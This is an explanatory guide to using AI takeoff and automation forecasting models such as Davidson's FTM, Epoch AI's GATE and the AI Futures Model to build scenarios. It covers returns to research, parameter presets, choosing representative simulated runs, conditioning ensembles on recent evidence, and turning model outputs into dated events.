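Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and the researchers now work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the series goes like this:

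| Returns to research (r) | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At 1.25, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so some physical limit would have to stop the doubling first.

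The starting speed matters too. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that AI able to automate AI research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If the first doubling took an eighth of a year instead of a full year, ten doublings would take about nine months at 1.25 and three years at 0.8. People might well call those three years an explosion, although progress would be slowing throughout.

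Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The threshold falls between these estimates, and most of their uncertainty ranges include it.

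Tadepalli argues that r alone isn't enough, because using only r implies that enough first-year students could replace one of the field's best researchers. His model has two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without any additional AI workers. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

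Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency by comparing its growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. After he removes the part of horizon growth that came from more computing power, the returns are 3.45. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that 96 test tasks are representative of AI research.

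In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo analysis, both conditions held in 49% of runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, as it was in 80% of runs, seems more reliable. Efficiency is also the hardest input to estimate, and estimates of its yearly improvement range from about 9% to more than threefold.

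By Tadepalli's account, *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency. It concentrates on measuring directly how progress responds to its inputs, whereas he derives those responses from a model of tasks. His approach needs more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. An earlier 2026 paper by Cunningham and Shetty compares AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. It treats AI labour as abundant, so efficiency can't be the bottleneck in its model.

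### Experiments need compute

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a project takes four days of coding and six days of running experiments, instant coding shortens it from ten days to six, and adding more AI coders won't shorten it any further.

Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experiments. The omission may also inflate his estimate of returns. AI companies acquired more computing power while they hired more researchers, so some of the progress he credits to staff probably came from running more experiments. He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, so even a small correction would put them below the threshold of 1.

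The AI Futures Model includes experiments, but its estimate of how much they limit progress is very uncertain. Its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to about 200 times. Near the bottom of that range, an automated coder (AC) would be a useful product but not much of a turning point.

Researchers with better taste could learn more from each experiment, which is why taste drives the model's third stage. A company with plenty of AI labour could also switch to research that needs less computing power. The evidence doesn't settle how much either would help. Estimates by Whitfill and Wu, cited by Tadepalli, range from labour being unable to replace computing power at all to labour replacing it fairly easily.

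### Choosing a model

GATE's ratio for software research is 1.25, which is above the threshold, but Potlogea and Ho say the model can't produce the popular kind of explosion, in which AI improves rapidly inside a company while the economy hardly changes. This is because the input to research in GATE is money, and the planner can spend much more of it only if the world economy produces much more. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, better AI supplies research labour directly.

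A writer who wants to depict both a company and an economy could combine two models, but needs to check that their assumptions about computing power are consistent. GATE's planner puts about a quarter of GWP into AI in the first year, while the company in the AI Futures Model increases its computing power at a much more ordinary pace. Combining the models unchanged would leave the company short of chips in a world spending trillions of dollars on them.

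| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explains** | How AI speeds up chip and software research; automation of cognitive tasks; GWP | Investment in AI; automation of all tasks; GWP | Automation of coding and research taste; software progress; dates of research milestones |
| **Takes as given** | Training needed for full automation; the effective FLOP gap; how fast investment grows before and after the world "wakes up" | Training needed for full automation; returns to research; a planner who knows the automation curve | Growth of the company's computing power and staff; how horizon, uplift or revenue relates to an AC |
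| **Omits** | Unemployment; slow adoption; politics | Companies and prices; discoveries outside AI; AI better than humans; politics | The wider economy; automation of chip research and production; separate limits on data; politics |
| **Story it can supply** | Years of partial automation in which research and the economy speed up together | A worldwide investment boom, followed by very fast growth | Events inside a leading AI company, from the last human coder to superintelligence |

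## Using conservative, central and aggressive settings as a set of scenarios

After choosing a model, a writer can quickly get several scenarios from it by running each of its presets, which are ready-made sets of parameter values with labels such as conservative, best guess and aggressive. All the runs use the same equations, so a reader can compare a slow, a middling and a fast future without knowing what any parameter means. The writer doesn't have to choose parameter values either. This is convenient but risky, because someone else decided what counts as fast, and nobody has worked out how likely each scenario is.

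### The settings on offer

Davidson gives every parameter in the FTM a best guess, a conservative value that implies a slower takeoff, and an aggressive value that implies a faster one.

Takeoff lasts about five years with the best-guess preset, but the median run in Davidson's ensemble takes 2.9 years. One reason is that he rejects draws in which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which lowers the median effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. His ensemble also allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work. A writer who presents the best-guess preset as typical is therefore describing a slower takeoff than most of the runs produce.

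GATE has a default and a range for each parameter. According to the technical paper, *GATE*, users can also load bundles such as the median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. The extremes are less likely for some parameters than for others. The range for training requirements, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, follows Cotra's distribution, while the range for how quickly an economy can add ordinary capital runs from half to double the default. For rho, Epoch AI used estimates from about −1.2 to −0.15, but GATE permits values from −5 to −0.2. Rho strongly affects output when automation is partial. In the earlier example, where AI does unlimited work on 30% of tasks, output rises 1.8-fold at the default rho, 1.3-fold at −5 and fourfold at −0.2.

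Potlogea and Ho instead compare two GATE runs. GATE A uses the defaults, and GATE B switches on all three add-ons that slow growth: the research wedge, investor uncertainty and no reallocation of workers. Readers can argue about whether each obstacle is realistic, which is harder to do with a label like "conservative". But switching on all three together doesn't show which one slowed growth. The wedge may matter least. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, which makes research spending count for a tenth as much, but at GATE's default exponent of 0.14 this slows progress by only about 28%.

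The AI Futures Project publishes results using the settings of individual forecasters, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland. Each set represents what one person believes, so its values should be consistent with one another. But the sets may not cover the range of reasonable opinion, because the forecasters work together and influence one another.

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek starts from AGI's arrival date instead. His three scenarios are business as usual, a baseline in which AGI arrives within 20 years, and an aggressive case in which it arrives within five. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, sets out the growth model behind these scenarios. They rank human tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually master more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks of still greater complexity, people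 never run out of work and wages can keep rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse.

Korinek's baseline and aggressive cases differ mainly in speed. The business-as-usual case is slower than both and also depends on a different assumption about human work.

### A faster takeoff can mean a later AGI

"Aggressive" is ambiguous because a setting that shortens takeoff can also delay AGI. Narrowing the effective FLOP gap in the FTM can do both. If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a narrower gap means that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs more compute and so arrives later. That AI then starts speeding up research later, which delays AGI.

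A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the largest training run is six OOMs short of AGI. Human effort alone adds about half an OOM a year, Davidson's rough average, and AI makes progress 2.5 times as fast once it can do 20% of tasks. (In the FTM the speed-up is gradual, but 2.5 is Davidson's estimate of the average effect across the gap.)

| Effective FLOP gap | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Takeoff duration | Years until AGI |
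|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 OOMs | 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 OOM | 10 | 0.8 | 10.8 |

Narrowing the FLOP gap from four orders of magnitude to one makes takeoff four times as fast but delays AGI by more than three years. Fradkin similarly found that lowering GATE's FLOP gap fraction delayed the surge in growth by a year.

Davidson's published dates are harder to interpret because he changes the training requirement and the gap together:

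| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors date | FTM date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

The FTM date gets later down the table because AGI takes more compute to train. The effect of the gap appears only in the last column, where the FTM's lead over Bio Anchors grows. (Davidson gives the last difference as eight years, but his dates are twelve years apart, so one of those figures must be wrong.) The growing lead fits his claim that a wider gap brings AGI forward, but can't prove it because the training requirement changes too.

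Training requirements don't have this ambiguity. When Davidson reran his Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation of cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 to 1.7 years.

A writer who wants the earliest possible AGI might therefore combine a low training requirement with a wide gap, but some of these combinations imply that AI should already be more capable than it is. If AGI took 10³⁰ FLOP to train and the gap were eight OOMs, AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take only 10²² FLOP. Developers had already used more than 100 times that much when Davidson wrote.

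### Setting everything to its extreme

An aggressive preset moves many parameters in the same direction. Suppose nine parameters affect the speed of takeoff equally and independently, their effects add up, and each follows a bell curve. A parameter at its 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations from its average, so setting all nine there shifts their sum by 9 × 1.28, or about 11.5. The standard deviation of the sum is only √9, or 3, because high values of some parameters usually offset low values of others. The sum is therefore 3.84 standard deviations from its average, and the chance of a result at least that extreme is roughly 1 in 16,500.

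The chance that all nine parameters fall at or below their 10th percentiles is one in a billion. But a story is mostly about the result, and other combinations of parameter values could produce the same result.

The same arithmetic shows how far to move each parameter for a result that has a one in ten chance of being matched or exceeded:

| Equal, independent parameters moved | Chance of a result this extreme, with each at its 10th percentile | Percentile for each that gives a 1 in 10 result |
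|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10th |
| 2 | 1 in 29 | 18th |
| 3 | 1 in 76 | 23rd |
| 9 | 1 in 16,500 | 33rd |

With nine parameters, then, fairly ordinary values are enough to produce an unusual world.

The extremes are more likely if the parameters are correlated. If every pair of the nine parameters had a correlation of 0.2, the chance would rise to about 1 in 120, and at 0.5 it would be 1 in 23. The extremes are also more likely if some parameters matter more than others. If one parameter mattered three times as much as each of the other eight, and all were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 3,200.

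Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis includes correlations of this kind. When investment grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually grows quickly in others, and a low training requirement tends to go with a narrow gap and fast-growing investment. These correlations make very fast and very slow takeoffs more common than they would be if the parameters were independent. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations too strong.

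Even so, the FTM's extreme presets are further out than the 10th percentile. For nearly every parameter, Davidson takes half his draws from between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. If a parameter's conservative value were 1 and its best guess 4, a tenth of the draws would be below about 1.3 and none below 1. The conservative and aggressive presets therefore put nearly every parameter at an end of its sampled range at the same time. The main exception is the training requirement, which he draws from an adjusted version of the Bio Anchors distribution.

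If nine independent parameters with equal influence on the result are all set to their 95th percentiles, the chance of a result at least that extreme is about 1 in 2.5 million. Yet Greenblatt found even GATE's 95th-percentile preset too slow. The odds apply only if the model is right, and no preset can represent a disagreement with its equations.

### When the story changes as well as the speed

Conservative settings can change what happens in a scenario as well as how fast it happens. When Alexander tried the FTM's conservative preset, the sudden acceleration in AI progress disappeared. He had already found two parameters that could remove it: how much parallel researchers get in one another's way, and how strongly unautomated tasks hold up research. Setting both back to normal didn't restore the acceleration. He concluded that something else in the preset must be responsible, though it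 was none of the obvious candidates.

Several small changes can together push the returns to research below the threshold of 1, even if none of them would do so alone. If the returns start at 1.25, one setting that lowers them by 5% leaves them at 1.19, but five such settings lower them to 0.97.

A writer can look for the cause by returning half of the parameters to their best guesses, seeing whether the acceleration comes back, and then repeating this within the half that contains the cause. With 66 parameters, this takes about seven runs if one parameter is responsible. If several are, the search may fail, and the writer will have to restore the parameters one at a time, keeping each at its best guess while restoring the next. This seems worth doing, because otherwise the writer can't explain the most important fact about the slow scenario.

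Presets also leave out possibilities that the equations don't contain. Davidson puts about a 6% chance on a substantial jump in AI progress around the human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The FTM assumes that abilities improve continuously, so its aggressive preset has no such jump. Presets don't cover who controls the technology or whether governments cooperate either, and in some scenario sets these are the main differences between scenarios.

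### Building a set deliberately

A writer can keep the convenience of a small set and avoid most of these problems with four steps.

1. **Choose the outcome that matters.** "Fast" can refer to an early AGI or to a short takeoff.
2. **Vary two or three influential parameters and keep the rest central.** Davidson finds that training requirements and the effective FLOP gap affect takeoff speed most. Epoch AI's list for GATE starts with much the same pair.
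3. **Attach a percentile to each story.** If the model has an ensemble, the writer can see where the result falls in it. Otherwise the table of percentiles above gives a rough estimate.
4. **Name each story after what differs.** With the training requirement fixed, a wide gap might become "Years of partial automation" and a narrow one "Late and sudden". Neither is the aggressive scenario, and a reader can tell what the writer changed.

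The third step can show that a set is narrower than it looks. Davidson's three combinations of training requirement and gap differ by six orders of magnitude in the compute needed for AGI, but their dates (2038, 2044 and 2050) all fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles of his main Monte Carlo analysis (2032.7 and 2070.3). A story at the 10th percentile needs full automation in about 2029, and so probably a training requirement well below 10³³ FLOP.

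The writer should also state whose distribution the percentile comes from. A takeoff of 0.8 years is at the 10th percentile in Davidson's ensemble, but at the 20th in his own forecast, which allows for sudden jumps and practical delays. A takeoff that fast or faster is therefore twice as likely in his forecast as in the ensemble. At the slow end, the 90th percentile is 12.5 years in the ensemble and 20 years in his forecast.

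## Choosing which simulated run to narrate

Unlike presets, an ensemble shows how unusual a story is, but the writer first has to choose one run from thousands, and their timelines can differ by decades. In the FTM's ensemble of 10,000 runs, a tenth reach full automation of cognitive tasks by mid-2029, while at least another tenth haven't reached it by 2100.

### How the draws shape the ensemble

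When a set of parameters implies that AI has already automated too much, Davidson redraws every parameter except the training requirement, because the Bio Anchors distribution already accounts for the fact that nobody seemed close to transformative AI. A low training requirement therefore stays in the ensemble, but only with an effective FLOP gap narrow enough that the AI of the time could do very little.

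Runs that reach AGI early also tend to have a fast takeoff. A writer who picks a run for its early date is probably picking a fast takeoff too, perhaps without meaning to.

The best-guess and median takeoffs differ by two years. About one of those years comes from the narrower gaps, and the other comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. Davidson's takeoff figures count only runs that reach full automation by 2100, so they leave out the slowest runs.

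The best-guess run reaches full automation in 2044, very close to the ensemble's median of 2043. But its five-year takeoff is at roughly the 67th percentile, based on interpolation between Davidson's published figures. A similar mismatch can occur in the AI Futures Model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the date with median parameters separately from the median date, and says the two can differ significantly.

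Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website with a summary of the 10,000 samples and a page for simulating one set of parameters at a time. A writer who wants to compare whole runs before choosing one would probably have to use the model's code and save every path.

### A curve of medians is not a run

Taking the median growth rate across all runs in each year and joining the points can produce a path that no run followed. Suppose an ensemble has three runs, and in each the economy grows 3% a year except for a single year of 30%, which comes at a different time in each run. The median is 3% in every year, so the joined path leaves out the jump that occurs in all three runs.

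| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 30% | 3% | 3% | 38% |
| Run B | 3% | 30% | 3% | 38% |
| Run C | 3% | 3% | 30% | 38% |
| Median for each year | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Average for each year | 12% | 12% | 12% | 40% |

Every run has a boom, but the "median world" never takes off, because in any year two of the three runs are growing at 3%. Averaging the runs is no better, since it gives three years of steady 12% growth, which occurs in none of them. The FTM's ensemble is very prone to this problem. Its median takeoff lasts about three years, while the middle 60% of its full-automation dates span nearly 38 years.

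Taking the median of the economy's size instead of its growth rate gives run B exactly. This works here because the runs differ only in timing, but it can fail when they also differ in shape.

A better method is to line the runs up by an event instead of by calendar year. Davidson does this in a table that counts backwards from full automation. The median doubling time of GWP is 21 years a decade before full automation, 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go, and 0.7 years with one to go. Lining the runs up this way preserves the acceleration, although Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the FTM ignores delays in deploying AI.

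Even this table doesn't describe a single simulated run. Davidson notes that he calculates the percentiles for each quantity separately, so the median for hardware will generally come from a different run than the median for software or GWP. The median date and median takeoff length can also come from different runs. Subtracting the median takeoff length of 2.9 years from the median date of 2043.3 gives 2040.4, but that needn't be the median date at which AI could readily automate 20% of tasks.

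Alexander's "mainline world", which he called an average of simulations, was almost certainly a single run. Davidson's captions describe the published curves as a simulation that uses his best guess for each parameter. A smaller inconsistency is that Alexander's post takes its curves from this best-guess run, whose takeoff lasts five years, but its three-year figure from the ensemble.

### Six rules and seven runs

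The rules for choosing a run can give quite different answers. Here is an invented ensemble of seven:

| Run | Full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 1 year |
| B | 2031 | 1 year |
| C | 2032 | 2 years |
| D | 2038 | 9 years |
| E | 2042 | 5 years |
| F | 2052 | 4 years |
| G | 2065 | 12 years |

| Rule | Choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess run | A separate run with central settings | It may be unusual for the ensemble |
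| Run closest to all the others (the medoid) | E | The answer depends on how the writer measures distance |
| Most probable region | A, B or C | The answer depends on how the writer groups the runs |
| Run nearest a percentile of one output, here the median date | D | The rule ignores everything else, and D has the second-slowest takeoff |
| Small diverse set | B, E and G | The set gives no sign of how likely each story is |
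| Runs in which a given policy fails | A, B and C, for a policy that takes three years | The choice is relevant only to that policy |

To find the medoid, the writer adds up each run's distances from all the others and picks the run with the smallest total. If a year's difference counts the same in either column, E is 12 + 4 = 16 years from A, and its distances from all six other runs add up to 93. C is next with 96, though it describes a very different future, and it becomes the medoid if the writer leaves out run G. So a writer who drops the runs that don't finish by 2100 may get a medoid with an earlier AGI. If effective compute is measured in raw FLOP, differences in it would outweigh all other differences, so it makes sense to compare orders of magnitude.

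The most probable region is even harder to identify, because it depends on how the writer groups durations. Davidson's percentiles put a tenth of takeoffs between 0.8 and 1.2 years, which is 25% of the runs per year of width. Between 1.2 and 2.9 years the figure is only 18%, so the likeliest takeoff seems to last about a year. But if the writer groups durations by ratio, the 1.2-to-2.9-year range has about 24% of the runs per doubling, against 17% for the 0.8-to-1.2-year range. The likeliest takeoff is then longer, while the median is the same under either grouping.

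For a single central story, it seems best to select the runs closest to the median date and narrate their medoid. Out of 10,000 runs, about 100 fall within half a percentile of the median date, and the medoid of those 100 has a typical date without being odd in other ways.

To write a set of stories, a writer can choose a few runs so that every other run is as close as possible to one of them. Choosing three runs this way from the invented ensemble gives B, E and G. Readers should know that B and E each represent three runs, while G represents only itself.

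Grid planners face a similar choice. France's main electricity network operator, Réseau de Transport d'Électricité, had 200 possible climate scenarios for locations across the country and wanted representative ones for its simulations. *Clustering high dimensional meteorological scenarios* describes an attempt to find them by grouping similar temperature series, and reports that the way distance between series is measured affects the result.

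### Looking for the runs in which a plan fails

If a government plans to start a three-year programme when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, the programme would finish after full automation in about half of the runs in Davidson's ensemble that reach full automation by 2100. A writer advising that government has a good reason to choose a run in which the programme finishes too late, even if that run isn't the most typical.

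Scenario discovery is a method for finding what such runs have in common. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) say that it defines scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. They evaluated its results through experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Bryant and Lempert's 2010 paper, *Thinking inside the box*, is a standard account of the method. A web guide to scenario discovery lists the paper alongside uses in water management and climate policy.

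A common algorithm for this is the patient rule induction method (PRIM):

1. Mark each run as a success or a failure for the policy.
2. Start with a "box" that covers the full range of every parameter.
3. Cut a thin slice off one side of the box, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the runs that remain.
4. Repeat, then choose a box that is simple enough to describe and contains enough of the failures.

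If the programme fails in 5,000 of 10,000 runs, PRIM might find a box with training requirements below 10³³ FLOP and a gap below three OOMs that contains 4,000 runs, of which 3,200 are failures. Its density, the share of its runs that fail, is 80%, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, is 64%. A smaller box might contain 1,500 runs, of which 1,425 are failures, which raises the density to 95% but lowers the coverage to about 29%. The limits of the first box give the writer a premise for the story, in which AGI turns out to be fairly easy to train and AI that can do a fifth of the work arrives shortly before AI that can do all of it.

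Marking each run as a success or a failure discards most of its history. Two runs might both reach full automation in 2043, one after a steady climb from 2030 and the other after stalling at 15% of tasks until 2040. *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering* instead groups whole trajectories, then finds the parameter values that the runs in each group share.

Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt's *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty* applies the same idea to the future of copper. It samples a wide range of parameters in two models, one that builds up demand from the bottom and one that works from the top down. It then clusters the trajectories, uses PRIM to find the conditions behind them, and picks out examples of undesirable ones. Using two models seems worth copying, since an ensemble of FTM runs can't show what would change if the FTM's equations were wrong.

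AI scenarios usually follow several quantities, such as automation, GWP and computing power. Steinmann (2024) extends scenario discovery to multiple outcomes that change over time and adds visual and statistical ways to evaluate the resulting set of scenarios.

The writer still has to decide what counts as similar. Two identical takeoffs five years apart look very different if the writer compares them year by year, but the same if the writer lines them up by the 20% milestone. Lining them up makes sense for a set of scenarios meant to show different kinds of takeoff, but not if the policy depends on the date.

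### Discarding runs that have already gone wrong

Davidson published his ensemble in 2023, and by late 2026 some of its runs disagree with events. Removing them is called conditioning.

The easiest way to rule out runs is to check whether AI can already do all cognitive work. In 3% to 4% of the runs in the main ensemble, and about 9% of those in the version with lower training requirements, it can by late 2026. Dropping these runs moves the median date roughly a year later in both cases.

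Evidence about investment, by contrast, suggests that runs in which investment is still growing slowly in 2026 are wrong. Davidson's best guess was that world spending on computing for AI would double about every three years once the world recognized AI's economic potential. The four companies in the Tom's Hardware count planned to raise their capital spending by about 77% in 2026, a pace that would double it in around fifteen months. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

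A run's level of automation is harder to check because nobody can directly observe what AI could readily automate. Davidson's rule of thumb is that each 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion of output a year. His best guess was that the world would "wake up" to AI at 6% of tasks (a footnote has 3%), or about $3 trillion a year. If investors woke up and spent more well before that, an ensemble that ties faster spending to automation may have few or no runs that match both actual spending and the estimated level of automation. The writer should then change the threshold and draw a new ensemble.

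The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected. It said that newer data moves the FTM's median for AGI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift is much larger than the one-year delay from dropping the runs that finished too soon, so a story set at the original median of 2043 would need a good explanation for why progress slowed.

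Selecting runs by one variable changes the distribution of the others. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, 17% of runs had a very strong feedback loop, in which research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among runs in which a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than an AC, arrived in 2027, 35% did. A writer who chooses an early run and then gives it an average takeoff ignores this connection.

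Strict tests quickly shrink an ensemble. If a tenth of the runs pass each of three independent tests, only about ten of 10,000 pass all three, which is too few for useful percentiles. The writer can instead keep every run and weight each one by how well it fits. With one common formula, a run gets a weight of 0.61 if it misses an observation by one standard error, 0.14 if it misses by two, and 0.01 if it misses by three. With either method, the evidence should count only once. If someone has already used 2026 data to set the parameters, filtering the runs with the same data makes the result look more certain than it is.

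Writers can also adjust the dates in a finished scenario as new evidence comes in. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At a constant pace in that range, an event that the scenario placed in October 2027, two and a half years after publication, would happen between January and November 2028. This correction is only rough, because the scenario's central claim is that the pace doesn't stay constant.

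### The most likely year or the middle one

When Kokotajlo and his co-authors began writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was close to his median for AGI. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later still. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal (most likely) year, and because changing it "would be annoying". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

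Lifland said in an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 50, 2026) that the authors could adjust the computing figures fairly easily after writing the story, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or making it twice as slow would have taken a lot of work. That is a good reason to choose the run before drafting.

The modal year can be well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. In Davidson's table for the FTM's main ensemble, full automation has the highest probability per year from mid-2029 to late 2032, more than ten years before the median. But the chance in each of those years is only about 3.2%, compared with about 2.8% in each year of the following decade. This small difference is a poor reason to set a story ten years earlier.

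Readers also confuse the modal year with the median. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with newer median dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the modal year of 2027 instead makes the delay look about a year longer.

The median date seems the better default for a story that readers will take as a forecast, because the event is as likely to come before it as after. An early date can still make a more useful story, since it leaves the least time to prepare. Alexander's description of *AI 2027* as a fast scenario is more informative than calling 2027 the most likely year.

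Another problem is that a writer who always picks the most likely event will leave out events that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. Lifland gave the example of something "super crazy" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Over three years, the chance that it happens at least once is 67%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should probably have included more events like this, though he knew that critics would then object to each one as unlikely. Nothing in an FTM run happens by chance once the parameters are set, so the writer has to add these events rather than look for them in a different run.

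### What to publish with the run

A short note can tell readers how the writer chose the run. For an invented example, it might read:

> This run reaches full automation in 2043 (50th percentile) and has a takeoff of 4.1 years (61st percentile). It is the medoid of the 100 runs nearest the median date in Davidson's 2023 ensemble, with no later evidence applied.

The percentiles show that the run is typical in both respects, and the rule lets others repeat the choice. The last phrase is a warning that the dates may be badly outdated. If the writer has conditioned the ensemble, the note should list the tests and how many runs passed them.

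The writer should also describe a few runs that are close to the chosen one but differ in something important to the plot. Suppose the story depends on GWP growing by 10% a year before AI can do half of all cognitive tasks. If this happens in nine of the ten nearest runs, the plot has reasonable support within the model. If it happens in only two, the plot depends on an unusual result, and the writer should choose another run or tell readers that the event is unusual.

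## Turning model variables into dated events

A model run produces rows of numbers. The row for 2031 might give the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI could automate and the amount of investment, but it doesn't include events such as product launches or layoffs. The table shows how much a model gives the writer for each of five common variables, and what a reader could compare each one with in the real world.

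| Variable | What the model fixes | What the writer invents | Observable counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Its effective compute each year | The developer, the product and the release date | Estimates of the computation behind released models |
| Share of tasks AI could automate | A percentage | The occupations, the places and the first employers to switch | Tests of AI on samples of real work |
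| AI workers | Computing power divided by the power each worker needs | What they work on, and who manages them | The number of AI chips in use, and the share running AI rather than training it |
| Research speed | How fast software and chips improve | The discoveries | How much less computation it takes to match an older system's score |
| Investment | Dollars a year | Who pays, who borrows and what they build | Capital spending in company accounts |

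### Training runs and investment

GATE has no product launches because Epoch AI simplifies training into a single run that lasts the whole simulation and grows a little each year. A writer who wants a new AI model to come out in March has to invent the model and the month, but can base its size on the simulated training run at that point.

A writer can use the quantities behind a curve to decide what caused an event. In the FTM, the largest training run grows because software improves, chips improve, the world spends more on AI chips, or one run uses a larger share of them. Davidson estimates that after the world "wakes up", and before counting any help from AI, the run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. This falls to about 0.4 once the share of chips can't rise further. Nearly half of the early growth therefore comes from giving one run a larger share of the chips. For those years, a scene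 where a company takes chips from its other projects would fit the run's growth at least as well as a scientific breakthrough.

Investment has to start before its results appear. Epoch AI cites a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. If a model run requires many new chips in 2031, construction of some of the factories should start by 2029. Announced investments can also cover several years. Potlogea and Ho mention Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, but a writer can't compare that full amount with one year on an investment curve.

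### Tasks and occupations

AI that can do 30% of tasks can't necessarily do 30% of jobs. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and he counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber looking for a leak is doing a cognitive task. He also cites 2018 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but could completely take over few of them. At 30%, a story could have some occupations disappearing, or nearly everyone keeping a job with a third less to do.

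Epoch AI doesn't specify which tasks are automated first in GATE, so every occupation named in a story based on the model is the writer's choice. According to the technical paper, *GATE*, economic incentives can affect when tasks are automated, but not in what order. If a strike in the story leads companies to automate warehouses before offices, that part of the plot comes entirely from the writer. The paper also lists laws that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges among the model's omissions.

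The solver's low resolution is another reason not to look for occupations in the curve. When it assigns AI workers, the solver represents all the tasks in the economy with 20 points, so each point stands for about 5% of tasks.

The writer still has to choose, and some choices are better supported than others. Putting office work before physical work is reasonable because AI has so far progressed more slowly on physical tasks. But that evidence comes from outside the model, and the writer should say so.

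### From what AI could do to what it does

Employers will start using AI for 20% of their work some time after AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, so a writer has to add a separate delay to date actual use. Potlogea and Ho make a similar distinction in a note on full automation, which they define as the point where AI is capable of every task, even if it does not perform them all.

The delay doesn't have to stay the same throughout the story. The FTM's best-guess run reaches full automation in 2044 after a five-year takeoff, so AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2039. Here is what different delays do to those dates:

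| Delay at 20% | Delay at 100% | AI in use for 20% of tasks | AI in use for 100% | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2039 | 2044 | 5 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 2044 | 2049 | 5 |
| 5 years | 1 year | 2044 | 2045 | 1 |
| 2 years | 10 years | 2041 | 2054 | 13 |

If the delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it shrinks, daily life changes much more suddenly than AI's abilities do. The delay could shrink if very capable AI helps organisations adopt it. It could also plausibly grow, if the last tasks to be automated belong to professions that can protect themselves. Davidson generally expects AI's impact to take off more slowly than its abilities, but he thinks much of the impact could come suddenly once AI is superhuman.

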